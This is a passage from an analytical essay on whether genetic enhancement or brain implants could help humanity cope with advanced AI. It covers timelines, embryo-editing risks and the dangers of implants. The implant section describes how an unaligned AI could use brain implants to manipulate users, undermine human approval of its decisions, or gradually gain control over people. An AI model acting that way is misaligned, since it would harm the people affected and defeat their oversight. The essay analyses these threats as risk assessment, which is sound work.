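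The AI Futures Project relies more on trends in what AI can already do. One trend is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. If the doubling continued, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028. However, METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and an AI that completes half of year-long software tasks could still be bad at much other work.

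The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a longer wait for a much more demanding kind of AI, one that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and people with an unusually good forecasting record expected it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so on these numbers the genetic plan has a fair chance of arriving in time. However, the Institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

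### Holding AI back until they do

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept this timeline because they want the world to stop frontier AI development first. On that timeline, the halt would have to last about 30 years before the first enhanced people began work, and longer if they needed another decade or two to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, but even that delay would end 15 to 20 years too early.

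Countries sometimes keep agreements for that long. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although several countries have built nuclear weapons outside it. An AI halt would be harder to maintain if computers and algorithms kept improving, since fewer people with less equipment could break it. Advocates of enhancement reply that this is a reason to start developing it now, because if a halt can't last forever, making enhancement available a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer.

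### Enhancing adults instead

A method that worked on adults would save more than twenty years. Benson-Tilsen considers several, including growing at least 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplanting them into the brain. He thinks editing genes in adult brain cells might add two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, and calls this an optimistic ceiling. The editing tools would have to reach a huge number of cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the genes that affect intelligence act in childhood. He dismisses stimulants, brain training and ordinary brain-computer interfaces as far too weak.

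Testing is also slow. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from millions of people who already have them, but there is no such population to study for an experimental brain treatment. Researchers would have to treat a few volunteers, wait perhaps a year for any effect to develop, and then distinguish it from the improvement that comes with taking IQ tests repeatedly. Animal studies can show whether a treatment is safe but reveal little about whether it would help someone prove theorems.

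Still, adult methods save enough time to allow for many failures. Suppose one needed six rounds of experiments lasting two years each. Starting in 2027, it would be ready in 2039, at least 16 years before the first genetically enhanced people turned 22. That is still after the Metaculus date for general AI, but it would be soon enough if AI were delayed to 2040. However, nobody knows whether six rounds would be enough, or even sixty, because there is no good evidence that any adult method would work. Anyone who expects advanced AI within 15 years and wants enhancement to help has little choice but to back adult methods, even though they are less certain.

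### Whether a small chance of arriving in time is enough

Benson-Tilsen replies that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AI will probably arrive first. He estimates that a way out of the danger in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by about one percentage point. This comes from a simple model in which AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it arrives between the 40th and the 50th year is then 0.9⁴⁰ − 0.9⁵⁰, or just under 1%. If the yearly chance is 5%, the same speedup would cut the risk by about five percentage points.

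The model's results for the timeline for genetic enhancement depend heavily on the forecast. The table counts from the end of 2026 and compares two cases, one in which enhanced people turn 22 in 2055 and one in which they do so in 2060.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even chance of AGI by about | No AGI by 2055 | No AGI by 2060 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2033 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 1.9 points |
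| 5% | 2040 | 22.6% | 17.5% | 5.1 points |
| 3% | 2049 | 41.3% | 35.5% | 5.8 points |

The 10% row is close to Metaculus's date for general AI. Someone who accepts that date should expect the genetic plan to fail about 19 times out of 20, but might still think a gain of 1.9 points is worth a lot of money when the alternative is extinction.

But those points are an upper limit. They equal the reduction in risk only if AGI would certainly cause a catastrophe without enhanced people and would certainly not cause one once they turn 22. If the chance of catastrophe without them were 50%, and they halved that chance, the 1.9 points would shrink to about 0.5. The model also leaves out any chance that the enhanced people would make AGI arrive sooner.

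Whether half a point is worth pursuing depends on what the same money and people could do elsewhere. Advocates argue that so few people work on amplification that the third to join could achieve more than the three-thousandth to join AI safety. Newcomers usually make more difference in a small field. But if AI is likely to arrive within ten years, work on treaties or alignment can affect the outcome in nearly every case, while genetic enhancement matters only in the few cases where AI takes far longer than expected.

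### Using AI to speed up biology

AI might also make enhancement arrive sooner. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. For genetic enhancement, this would shorten only the laboratory work, not the time children take to grow up. If AI cut the laboratory work from ten years to two, the first enhanced people would still not turn 22 until about 2052.

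Methods for enhancing adults would benefit much more from AI, which could design better gene-editing tools, predict which treatments were likely to fail and decode brain signals more accurately, as it already does for Neuralink's participants. The length of human trials would then limit progress. However, Amodei's prediction is about what happens after powerful AI exists, by which he means systems that surpass Nobel laureates in most fields. People who want enhancement to prepare for such systems would be relying on those systems to provide it. Weaker AI would be safer to use, but it would also speed up AI research, and a new training method takes months to test, while a brain treatment takes years.

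## The hazards of genetic modification

A mistake in germline editing can end up in every cell of a child's body, including the eggs or sperm, so the child's own children could inherit it. Benson-Tilsen is confident that germline engineering will work, but he admits in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that a baby, unlike an adult volunteer, can't consent to it. Some of the hazards are medical, but those that come from how parents, companies and governments might use the technology are more likely to affect AI.

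### How editing works and where it fails

Biologists usually edit genes with CRISPR–Cas9. They make a short piece of RNA that matches about 20 letters of the DNA they want to change. The RNA guides a protein, Cas9, to that place, where it cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the cut. It may rejoin the ends, usually losing or gaining a few letters, which is enough to disable a gene. To write a particular sequence, biologists supply a template, which the cell may or may not copy.

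Cas9 sometimes cuts DNA at unintended places that nearly match the guide. Even when it cuts the right place, the cell may lose thousands of DNA letters instead of a few, or lose the whole end of a chromosome. If editing continues after the embryo has begun to divide, its cells end up with different changes, a condition called mosaicism. Davies, in *The technical risks of human gene editing*, says that numerous studies have found unexpected mutations and mosaicism.

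The first published attempt to edit the genes of human embryos went badly. In *CRISPR/Cas9-mediated gene editing in human tripronuclear zygotes* (2015), Puping Liang and colleagues injected 86 embryos that could not have developed into babies. The Cas9 enzyme cut the target gene in 28 of the 54 embryos they tested, and only four contained the sequence the researchers wanted. The edited embryos were also mosaic, meaning that the edits differed from cell to cell.

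Hong Ma and colleagues seemed to do much better in *Correction of a pathogenic gene mutation in human embryos* (2017). They used sperm from a man with one copy of a mutation that causes heart disease, so about half of the embryos would have been healthy anyway. When they injected Cas9 into eggs that were already fertilised, 13 of 54 embryos were mosaic, compared with only one of 58 when they injected it together with the sperm. Of those 58, 42 appeared to have two healthy copies of the gene.

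Some of those successes may have been failures, because the usual test reads only the DNA around the target. If the father's copy was lost along with a large piece of chromosome, the test finds only the mother's healthy copy. Michael Zuccaro and colleagues looked for such losses in *Allele-specific chromosome removal after Cas9 cleavage in human embryos* (2020) while trying to correct a mutation that causes blindness. About half of the cuts stayed unrepaired, and the embryos then lost one or both arms of the chromosome.

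Nada Kubikova of the University of Oxford presented similar results at a fertility conference in 2023. Her team cut the DNA of 33 embryos. The embryos rejoined the ends of 51% of the cuts, left 40% unrepaired, and repaired only 9% by the copying process that a precise correction requires. *Frequent loss of heterozygosity in CRISPR-Cas9–edited early human embryos* (2021), by Gregorio Alanis-Lobato and colleagues, gives a lower rate of unintended changes, about 16% of the cells analysed. These experiments were small and cut different genes, so they don't establish a general failure rate, but all the rates they found are far too high for making a baby.

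Each of the newer methods fixes part of the problem. High-fidelity versions of Cas9 make fewer cuts at sites that nearly match the guide, but they can still cause large deletions at the intended site. Base editors change one letter chemically without cutting both strands, which makes large deletions much less likely. However, in *Cytosine base editor generates substantial off-target single-nucleotide variants in mouse embryos* (2019), Erwei Zuo and colleagues found that one type of base editor caused more than 20 times as many stray mutations as Cas9, while another type caused hardly any. Prime editors cut only one strand and can write any short sequence, but the edit often succeeds in only a small share of cells.

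None of these tools prevents mosaicism, which depends mainly on when the editing happens. Testing the embryo can't rule it out either. If 20% of an embryo's cells carry a fault and a clinic removes five cells at random, the chance of missing the fault is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A better solution would be to edit stem cells, read the whole genome of one that came out correctly, and make eggs or sperm from its descendants. But cells that grow for months in a dish can pick up mutations that help them multiply, including ones that cause cancer, and the problem of their epigenetic marks is still unsolved.

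### The He Jiankui case

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV rely on to enter cells. Their father had HIV. *Rewriting Nature* describes the procedure as a relatively simple change to standard IVF. The girls didn't need it, because clinics could already prevent a father's HIV from reaching an embryo. He Jiankui's own data suggested that one twin still had a normal copy of the gene, that not all cells carried the same edits, and that none of the changes exactly matched the natural variant that protects people from HIV.

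He Jiankui was trying to disable a single gene, which is about the easiest edit there is. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, wrote in response to such experiments that the technology was too undeveloped to use in the human germline, and that scientists didn't understand well enough how it works in embryos.

### Why intelligence is harder to edit

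Correcting a single faulty gene could prevent some serious diseases, but no single edit could make an ordinary child a genius. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals*, found 205 regions of the genome that correlate with intelligence, and studies with larger samples keep finding more. *Gene discovery and polygenic prediction* (2018), by James Lee and colleagues, covered 1.1 million people and found 1,271 variants that correlate with years of schooling. One copy of a typical variant is associated with less than two extra weeks of school.

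If each edit added 0.3 IQ points, a gain of 30 points would take 100 edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a serious fault, the chance of completing all 100 without a serious fault would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would require cutting the fault rate to about one in 2,000 edits.

Biologists would also have to know which variants to change. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant that has no effect on intelligence can still predict it, because it is usually inherited with one that affects it. This hardly affects embryo selection, because the child gets the whole stretch. But editing only the variant that has no effect would risk harming the child for no benefit.

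Benson-Tilsen's iterated meiotic selection would avoid this problem, since it recombines whole stretches of DNA instead of rewriting letters. Writing as tsvibt (2022), he describes a different problem in *Downside risks of genomic selection*, which lists everything he could think of that might go wrong. Repeated selection tends to give a child two identical copies of the same stretch, which leaves no healthy copy to mask any harmful variant in it. He thinks technicians could spot this by reading the genome before using the cell.

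Many variants also affect more than one trait, and the side effects can be good or bad. Savage and colleagues found that variants for higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, but a slightly higher chance of autism. These associations are averages over ordinary people, and nobody has seen a person with hundreds of such variants added at once.

Benson-Tilsen's essay illustrates the danger with Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. Wadlow's height came from a hormonal abnormality rather than from many small variants, but the human body evidently can't cope with being that tall. Benson-Tilsen wonders whether extreme intelligence could similarly come with a skull too large for a safe birth, poor blood flow in the brain or a higher risk of brain cancer. He doesn't know how likely any of these are.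 A gain of 15 points would stay within the range of people who already exist and are mostly healthy, but he is aiming for an IQ of 205, which is outside that range.

### Editing many variants to prevent disease

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, were the first to try to predict how editing specific variants would affect common diseases. Their model assumes that risk follows a bell curve and that people beyond some threshold become ill. A modest shift of the whole curve therefore leaves far fewer people ill. For a disease that affects 5% of people, for example, shifting the curve down by one standard deviation reduces the share to about 0.4%.

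For each disease, Visscher and colleagues took up to ten variants from earlier genetic studies and calculated the effect of giving someone two copies of the protective version of each.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.2% |
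| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

For diabetes and heart disease, much of the gain from editing comes from introducing rare protective variants. A single edit would often achieve much less. Changing the best-known Alzheimer's variant would lower the risk from 5% to 2.9%, but embryo screening can already lower it to 3.2%.

The results depend on assumptions that nobody can meet today. Visscher and colleagues assumed that every variant was causal, that the variants' effects added up, and that the editing did no other damage. If the two strongest variants for heart disease were not causal, the risk after ten edits would be about 0.6% instead of 0.2%. They also calculated that edited people could be substantially less healthy or fertile if the probability of off-target effects reached 20% and those effects were harmful enough. Large changes might even prevent an embryo from surviving.

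They think editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. A child conceived in 2055 would turn 22 in about 2078, roughly two decades later than if strong genetic methods arrived in the 2030s. Benson-Tilsen hopes to avoid some of the delay by using selection instead of hundreds of edits, but advocates who are counting on editing would need AI development to stay paused for half a century.

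Nature published a critical response in the same issue, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), by the geneticists Shai Carmi and Kevin Mitchell and the legal scholar Henry Greely. They argue that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain, even if modelling suggests that embryo editing could in theory make common diseases less likely.

Visscher and colleagues concede many of the uncertainties. One safeguard they suggest is to allow only combinations of variants that already occur in living people. But they estimate that one person in two billion has all ten protective variants for Alzheimer's disease, which would leave about four people in the world to study. On present evidence, the critics are right that this kind of editing is unproven. Their objection is stronger for intelligence, which would probably take many more edits.

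### Inequality, coercion and lost diversity

Editing that worked perfectly could still do harm if only the rich could afford it. In the model by Visscher and colleagues, inequality in the risk of disease rises as the first people use editing, and falls below its original level only once more than half of the population has edited genomes. Editing requires IVF, so it may never reach half the population. Poor countries might not be able to offer it. If public funding gave priority to families with the highest risks, editing might reduce inequality from the start.

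Enhancing intelligence would make the problem worse in one respect because, unlike a healthier heart, it would give a child an advantage over others competing for the same university places. Parents who did not want to edit their children might feel that they had to. Benson-Tilsen warns that such competition could favour ambition or ruthlessness over kindness and happiness, and lead people to invest less in children with unselected genomes.

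Governments could apply pressure more directly. Benson-Tilsen lists several misuses, including a state selecting children for obedience or willingness to commit violence. As his main safeguard, *The principle of genomic liberty* proposes that parents should have the right to choose their children's genomes. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* supports this by arguing that someone who believes in a single standard of good traits can easily come to believe in good and bad people or races, and then to justify forced sterilisation. If parents decide for themselves, no official has to define a good trait.

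This protects parents from the state, but a couple could still select for obedience in their own child. It also doesn't stop competition between families, who can all choose freely and still end up with children more ruthless than any of them wanted. Visscher and colleagues would rely on voluntary use, neutral counselling and regulations that limit editing to changes that improve well-being. Both proposals rule out forced use, but a ban on selecting for obedience would also restrict the freedom that Benson-Tilsen wants to protect.

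The two sides also seem to disagree about diversity. Benson-Tilsen points to Holstein dairy cattle, which number in the many millions but, because of breeding, have only the genetic variety of a population of fewer than 100. Visscher and colleagues consider the worry mostly unfounded for people, because a few edits would leave tens of thousands of other variants unchanged. Both may be right about the technique they have in mind, since making ten edits in one generation is very different from selecting strongly over many generations. Benson-Tilsen also worries about losing variety in how people think. If enhanced researchers were all selected for the same test scores, they might all be good and bad at the same kinds of problems.

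Countries may disagree about which genetic modifications to allow. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India supported editing babies to make them more intelligent, far more than in any other country surveyed. They suggest that countries with stricter rules might feel pressure to relax them to avoid falling behind.

### The law and the companies

Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit the creation of genetically modified children, according to *Briefly Noted* by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the practice. The treaty, the Oviedo Convention, binds only the European countries that have ratified it. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime after the He case. In the United States, Congress gives the FDA no money to review such treatments, which in practice prevents clinical trials, as the Wilson Center's *How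 to Optimize Human Biology* explains. This rule lapses unless Congress renews it in its spending laws, so it is easier to drop than a permanent ban.

In a 2019 Nature article, a group of scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium of about five years on clinical uses of heritable human genome editing. That period ended without a binding international agreement. In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium. It would last until 2035, about when the most optimistic advocates hope to have strong genetic methods ready.

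Several startups in the San Francisco area want to edit embryos anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that the local radio station KQED discussed in December 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has invested in one of them, Preventive, so he has a stake in germline editing as well as in Merge Labs. Another startup, Manhattan Genomics, has recruited advisers, and its founder, Cathy Tie, says the aim is only to correct genetic diseases, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2025). But methods that became safe for correcting disease would also make enhancement easier to attempt, whatever their inventors intended.

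### Which hazards would raise the risk from AI

Most of the medical hazards have nothing to do with AI. If 1,000 couples edited their embryos and 100 of the children became seriously ill as a result, their families would suffer terribly, but an AI catastrophe would be about as likely as before. That suffering is reason enough to forbid unsafe editing.

A genetic variant that raises IQ might also make people slightly less kind or cautious, which could increase the risks from AI if some of them worked on it. Benson-Tilsen raises this possibility but gives no evidence that many variants have this effect.

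Conflict between countries is a more plausible link. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that a quarrel over enhancement could distract governments from AI and make it harder for them to agree on limits. A government might also rush to build AGI because a rival had an enhancement programme and refused to share it. Within a country, people who felt left behind by the enhanced might give up hope of influencing the future and stop pressing for controls on AI.

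The evidence for this is weak, and Benson-Tilsen offers only arguments. History suggests that countries can disagree about genetics and still work together. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a trade complaint against the European Union over genetically modified crops, but they continued to cooperate with it on security and many other matters. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while they were backing opposing sides in the Vietnam War. Scientists around the world, including in China, condemned He's work.

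Those examples may be too reassuring, because no government thought modified maize would determine which country was most powerful. Governments might see an enhancement programme as more like a weapon. The first enhanced children would need about two decades to grow up, which would give rivals time to respond, but rivals could start accelerating AI as soon as they heard about the programme.

Even a small setback to diplomacy could cancel much of the benefit of enhancement. Suppose an AI treaty has a 30% chance of success and would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. The overall risk is then 17%. If a dispute over enhancement lowered the treaty's chance to 27%, the risk would rise to 17.3%. This 0.3-point increase would offset more than half of the 0.5-point reduction from genetic enhancement in the example with a 10% yearly chance of AGI. These numbers are invented. The harm to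 diplomacy could also begin decades before any enhanced child was old enough to help.

Benson-Tilsen also suggests that countries willing to defy international pressure over enhancement would tend to defy rules on AI. This may well be true, but it wouldn't show that enhancement increased the danger, because a government that ignores other countries' objections would probably have ignored an AI treaty anyway.

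Damage to the reputation of AI safety could come much sooner. Undark (2026) describes a meeting about genetic engineering at Lighthaven, a California base for the rationalists, a community with a strong interest in AI risk. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded, organised the meeting. In his 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen warned that a scandal in genetic selection could discredit alignment research if one funder supported both.

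AI safety and genetics are socially connected, and people have lost their positions over scandals in genetics. The physicist Steve Hsu, for example, resigned from a senior university post after protests that were partly about his discussion of genetics and intelligence. There is no comparable evidence yet that AI safety has lost money or political support because of genetics. But if a child fell ill because someone had edited her genome to reduce the risk from AI, opponents of AI regulation would have an easy way to discredit people who worry about that risk. Funders could cheaply reduce this danger by keeping the two fields in separate organisations and refusing to pay for editing that would be unsafe by ordinary medical standards.

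## The hazards of brain implants connected to AI

A company that makes a brain implant can keep changing its software for as long as the device is connected, whereas a clinic that edits an embryo can't update the child's genes years later. The company may also continuously receive data from the user's brain. The possible harm depends largely on what the device does. One that only reads brain signals can expose what the user thinks or feels, while one that also writes signals into the brain could change those thoughts and feelings.

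### What a device can reveal by reading

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Erin Kunz and colleagues tested whether a speech implant could pick up words that people only imagined saying, as well as those they tried to say. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, their software got up to 74% of the imagined words right. When participants counted shapes on a screen, it could also detect some of the numbers, although nobody had asked them to imagine speaking. The researchers then set the software to decode nothing until the user imagined an unusual phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

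The lock keeps a user from blurting things out by accident, but it doesn't protect her from a company that stores the raw signals and decodes them later with better software. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, is worried about some commercial uses, including neuromarketing, advertising to people while they sleep, and "closed-loop environments", in which software adapts to someone's brain signals in real time.

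A brain implant that only reads can still help an AI influence its user in a closed loop, where the AI adjusts what it says in response to the readings. An AI selling insurance, for example, could detect that an argument had made the user anxious rather than interested and switch to another before she spoke. Robert Long hoped that brain recordings would teach AI what people value, but they could also teach it what persuades people.

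For now, software usually has to learn each person's signals separately, and an implant placed to detect attempted speech is in a poor location for detecting political loyalties. Companies can also learn a lot about people's moods without implants, so UNESCO's guidance also covers eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance when they are used to infer mental states.

### What a device can change by writing

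The best evidence about writing to the brain comes from deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient whose stimulator let him move but also made him manic. With the stimulator off, he was competent to make decisions but severely disabled. In that state he chose to have it turned back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

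In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music while a brain stimulator was treating his obsessive-compulsive disorder. The passion disappeared whenever the stimulation stopped. His doctors hadn't intended this effect, and he experienced the new taste as his own.

These cases show that stimulation can alter moods and desires, but not that anyone can use it to give a person a chosen belief. Making someone manic requires far less precision than making her support a particular treaty.

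Some implants already both record and stimulate brain activity. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported on a woman with severe depression whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her symptoms, then stimulated another part of her brain for about six seconds. Her symptoms soon eased. She had agreed to this goal, but the same method could be used for a goal that someone else chose. Futurism's *Brain Hacking* describes a warning in Nature from 27 neuroscientists, ethicists and engineers that such technology could give companies, hackers and governments new ways to exploit and manipulate people.

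Brain implants could cause harm that nobody intends. In *Cause Area*, a survey of how neurotechnology might help or harm humanity, Milan Cvitkovic (2022) imagines a device that raises people's earnings but slightly reduces their empathy. Many would adopt it for the money, and afterwards they might not mind the loss. Asking users whether they liked the device wouldn't detect this value drift. It would be better to ask them after switching it off, as the Dutch doctors did, although this works only if the effects wear off.

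### An AI that acts through a person

An unaligned AI that could write to its human partner's brain might gain more by changing what she wanted than by removing her, because she would still have her job, her legal authority and her colleagues' trust. Cvitkovic gives the example of government officials with implants that curb impulsive behaviour. An AI that gained control of the implants could make them more reckless or vengeful and so escalate a conflict.

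A common safeguard is to have a human approve an AI's decisions. UN News (2025) quotes UNESCO's Dafna Feinholz as saying that "humans have to be in the loop". This safeguard would fail if the AI could alter the approver's judgement through a brain implant, because the approval would then be very weak evidence that the decision was sound.

AI could also gain control over people through their implants gradually. A participant in a 2023 online discussion of brain interfaces outlined a story in which AI models first adjust people's moods to treat depression, then to make healthy people more productive, and finally to help them coordinate. Each step might be popular, and the AI would not need secret access to anyone's implant.

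Cvitkovic also raises the main reason for doubt, which is that an AI able to manipulate people so precisely might not need implants, because it could persuade, bribe or impersonate them. Implants would add much to the danger only if changing someone's brain were easier than these methods, and at present it is far harder. A read-only implant would remove the most direct means of manipulation, but it could still show an AI whether its persuasion was working.

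### Whether implants could make a dictatorship permanent

Governments with access to brain implants might be as dangerous as AI. Rafferty (2020) argues in the Effective Altruism Forum post *A new x-risk factor* that brain-computer interfaces could let a totalitarian state last forever. Such states usually fall because citizens or members of the elite secretly turn against them, or because a foreign power defeats them. Implants that read brain activity could expose dissenters before they spoke to anyone, and implants that alter it could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent dissent by making people feel loyal. Nuclear weapons would deter invasion.

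The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian state would need to rule the whole world to be stable, because its people would otherwise compare their lives with those of people in freer countries. Rafferty thinks implants would remove this requirement, since a government could suppress the envy these comparisons cause. Democracies would still collapse from time to time, but no country would return to democracy, so dictatorships would fill the world even if none of them conquered another country.

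Rafferty multiplies five probabilities to estimate the risk over the next 100 years. He gives one set he considers very cautious and another he considers more realistic.

| Step | Cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|
| People develop suitable devices and adopt them widely | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their populations | 30% | 70% |
| Such dictatorships spread across the world | 5% | 10% |
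| They control practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| They last as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

He compares the lower result with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 0.1% for existential risk from nuclear war over a century, and with a figure of 0.5% for lasting global totalitarianism, which he derives from Caplan. He is only moderately confident that his numbers are right to within a factor of ten. That caution is justified, because halving each of the first three probabilities would lower the total from 0.85% to about 0.1%, Ord's figure for nuclear war.

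In a reply to the post, Carl Shulman doubted the first step. He expected AGI to arrive before any technology that could read and control a whole population's thoughts, because developing that technology requires slow experiments on living brains. He also thought free societies could use the technology to protect themselves. Soldiers, for example, might swear to defend the constitution and let inspectors verify their sincerity through implants. But he thought Rafferty's estimate for global spread was too low, because a dictatorship that led in AI or space colonisation could outgrow every other country.

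Other readers questioned how complete the control would be. One pointed out that the plan needs cheap, precise devices that can read from and write to the brain. These would probably require surgery, and regulators could restrict them to medical use. The same reader suggested that people punished for certain thoughts might learn to think them in ways the software didn't recognise. Another asked why a regime would keep the same aims for thousands of years, when dictators die or change their minds and their successors have their own plans. A global disaster could also destroy the technology that kept everyone obedient.

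These doubts matter because Rafferty's argument depends on dictatorships almost never ending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each free country has a 20% chance per century of becoming an implant dictatorship. If none ever recovers, only about a third of the free countries will still be free after 500 years, and eventually none will. But if each dictatorship has a 5% chance per century of becoming free again, the share of free countries will settle at 5/(20 + 5), or one in five, which would be terrible but not irreversible.

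niplav considers the post a noteworthy contribution but observes that it doesn't deal with AI alignment. It doesn't need to, because the AI in Rafferty's scenario obeys its owners perfectly. AI matters because it makes watching people cheap. The East German secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989 in a country of some 16 million, and software could monitor many more people with far fewer staff. It could do much of this through phones and cameras, however, so a good part of the risk would exist without implants. The distinctive danger of implants is that a government could use them to change what people want.

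Rafferty also doubts Musk's hope that implants will protect people from AI, and argues that it would be unwise to create one existential risk for only a chance of reducing another, especially if there are safer ways to reduce the second.

### Injuries, faults and abandoned patients

The harms documented so far are much more ordinary. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a medical review, summarises the BrainGate trials, in which 14 people had implants for an average of 872 days between 2004 and 2021. Researchers recorded 342 adverse events, of which 68 were related to the device. Six of those 68 were serious, or about one for every five and a half years of use. Most of the device-related problems involved irritated skin around a connector that passed through the scalp. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* reports that the devices caused no deaths, permanent disabilities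 or infections inside the skull.

Fourteen people are too few to rule out rare disasters. If a device killed 5% of its users, the chance of seeing no deaths among 14 would still be almost 50%. In a separate trial, reported in *Neuromotor prosthetic to treat stroke-related paresis*, the only participant developed a scalp infection a week before surgeons were due to remove the implant, despite antibiotics and regular cleaning.

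There is much more evidence on deep brain stimulation. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study*, a BrainGate paper, cites an analysis of 1,714 patients in which 3.4% had infections, 2.4% had haemorrhages and 2.3% had seizures. Someone with a disabling tremor may accept those risks. But Musk wants billions of people to be able to join with AI, and a billion operations at the same rate would cause 24 million haemorrhages. Electrodes that stay near the brain's surface might be safer, but a healthy person has less to gain from any operation.

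Implants can also fail without injuring anyone. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that about 85% of the threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain had slipped out of place. Neuralink adjusted its software to make better use of the remaining electrodes, and he regained control of the cursor.

A working implant can become useless if its maker loses interest or runs out of money. Second Sight sold an artificial retina that gave blind people a limited form of vision. As Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022), the company stopped supporting it, leaving more than 350 users with ageing technology in their eyes.

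Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely, and she came to feel that it was part of her. After its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the working implant, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. The device could only read her brain activity, not write to her brain, yet losing it changed her sense of who she was. The more completely someone merged with an AI, the worse such a loss would be, and the more power the implant's maker would have to raise its prices or change its terms.

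### How secure current implants are

*Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), by Tyler Schroder and colleagues at Yale, concludes that implants are at more risk from remote attacks than from physical tampering. Attackers could, for example, steal health data or cause movements the patient didn't intend. The researchers want manufacturers to encrypt data, strictly control who can change the software, minimize network connections and allow updates without surgery. They analyzed a hypothetical device, so the paper identifies plausible dangers but doesn't measure how secure any particular product is.

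No attack on a patient's brain implant appears to have been publicly confirmed. *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026), an article from the law firm Cooley, calls the vulnerabilities theoretical. But so few people have the newer implants that attackers have had little reason to try, so the lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence about what would happen if millions of people had them.

Pacemakers provide a precedent. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update to fix security weaknesses in about 465,000 of them. It knew of no patients harmed by an attack, but patients had to visit a clinic to get the update. The FDA now says developers of implanted brain-computer interfaces should generally submit the more detailed of its two levels of software documentation. This helps reviewers find faults before a device goes on sale, but an implant may stay in someone's head long after its security is outdated.

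### Laws on neural data and mental freedom

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for common security standards, forbids pressuring people to use the technology, and rejects its use to improve the performance of healthy children. Under the standard, employers may introduce neurotechnology only if each worker actively agrees and can withdraw at any time. Governments should ensure that nobody uses it for social control, to enforce political conformity, or for "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states".

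The standard isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes. Its wording on surveillance would also be a weak defence against a dictatorship, which can make almost any surveillance lawful. And a worker's right to refuse may offer little protection if colleagues with implants get all the promotions.

Some laws on brain data do bind companies. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data recorded from a former senator's brain. In the United States, four states have passed laws protecting neural data since 2024, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’*. California's law covers measurements of the nervous system but, unlike UNESCO's guidance, not conclusions that a company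 draws from other information. In September 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission study what further protection people need.

These laws mainly restrict what companies may do with data they have collected. They would not determine who may change the settings of a device that affects its user's desires, or what the maker owes the user if the company closes. A law could require makers to set aside money for long-term support and to let users run their implants without a connection to the company.

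### Developing protective devices first

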